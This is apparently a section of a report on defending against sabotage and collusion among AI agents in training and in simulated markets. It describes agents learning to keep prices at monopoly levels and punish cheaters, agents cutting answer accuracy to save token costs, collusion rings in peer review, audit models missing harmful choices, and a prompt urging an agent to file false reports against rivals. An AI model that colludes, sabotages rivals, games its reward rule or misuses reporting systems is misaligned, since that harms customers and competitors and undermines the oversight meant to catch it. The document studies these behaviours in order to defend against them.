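An absolute target removes the motive for sabotage that comes from comparison. In training, a developer can compare an attempt with the model's own prediction of how well it should do, instead of with other attempts in the group. Tran and Yu used such a method to check their results. However, the developer has to train the model to make this prediction, and an attempt may get credit for an easy task or lucky conditions that a comparison within the group would have cancelled out.

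Absolute rewards also leave sellers free to collude. Tran and Yu found that models trained against an undercutting rival sometimes learned to match price cuts. When copies of these models then played each other, they could keep prices near the monopoly level, and in four of nine runs they punished cheating enough to make it unprofitable.

An absolute reward does not protect anything it leaves out, either. In one of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, agents had to pay for each token (a small unit of text) they produced but lost nothing for a wrong answer. Over 25 rounds, their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. Customers would have received worse answers, even though the agents were not harming rivals.

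Isolating agents by giving each its own copy of the environment is probably the most dependable protection against direct sabotage, because it works whatever the agents' motives are. Developers sometimes share environments because separate copies use more memory and computing power. Isolation also prevents agents from helping each other. When Anthropic set Claude Mythos Preview agents to look for software vulnerabilities, a group that could communicate found 266 and independent agents found 21. The group used about four times as much computation and could search more of the code. In the code that both searched, they found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per unit of computation. But only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, so a developer who isolates every agent may miss some that a group would find.

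An organiser cannot fully isolate agents that review each other's work, but can stop them from choosing whom they review. In Li and colleagues' simulation with 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.24 percent of its papers accepted through collusion when the conference assigned reviewers at random, and 71 percent when the conference granted 30 percent of members' requests to review each other. Random assignment should also make it harder to reach a particular victim, but it may send papers to less suitable reviewers.

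Audits are useful only if the auditor can recognise harm. When Sakib and colleagues asked three leading models to check the meme agents' decisions, each caught half or fewer of the harmful choices. A small model they trained for the job was right 97.5 percent of the time, but its input included fields that could reveal the meme's category, and the researchers have not yet tested it without them. On two other collections of memes, its accuracy was 78 and 58 percent.

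A reporting system can become a means of sabotage. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent that the total reward is limited and urges it to find excuses to report its competitors, so that the system will remove them. An auditor therefore has to check the reports as well as the accused agents, and penalising false reports may discourage honest ones.

**Hidden standings.** Concealing interim results protects leaders in human contests, but it may do less for AI agents, which may be able to infer who is ahead from shared files or public prices. In group-relative training, an agent normally can't see the scores of other attempts anyway, but the scores still determine which behaviour becomes more common. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents never learned how the market paid them or how well they were doing, yet the population adapted to the payment rule within 25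 rounds. Training can therefore favour sabotage that happens to work, even when hiding the standings stops agents from deliberately targeting the leader.
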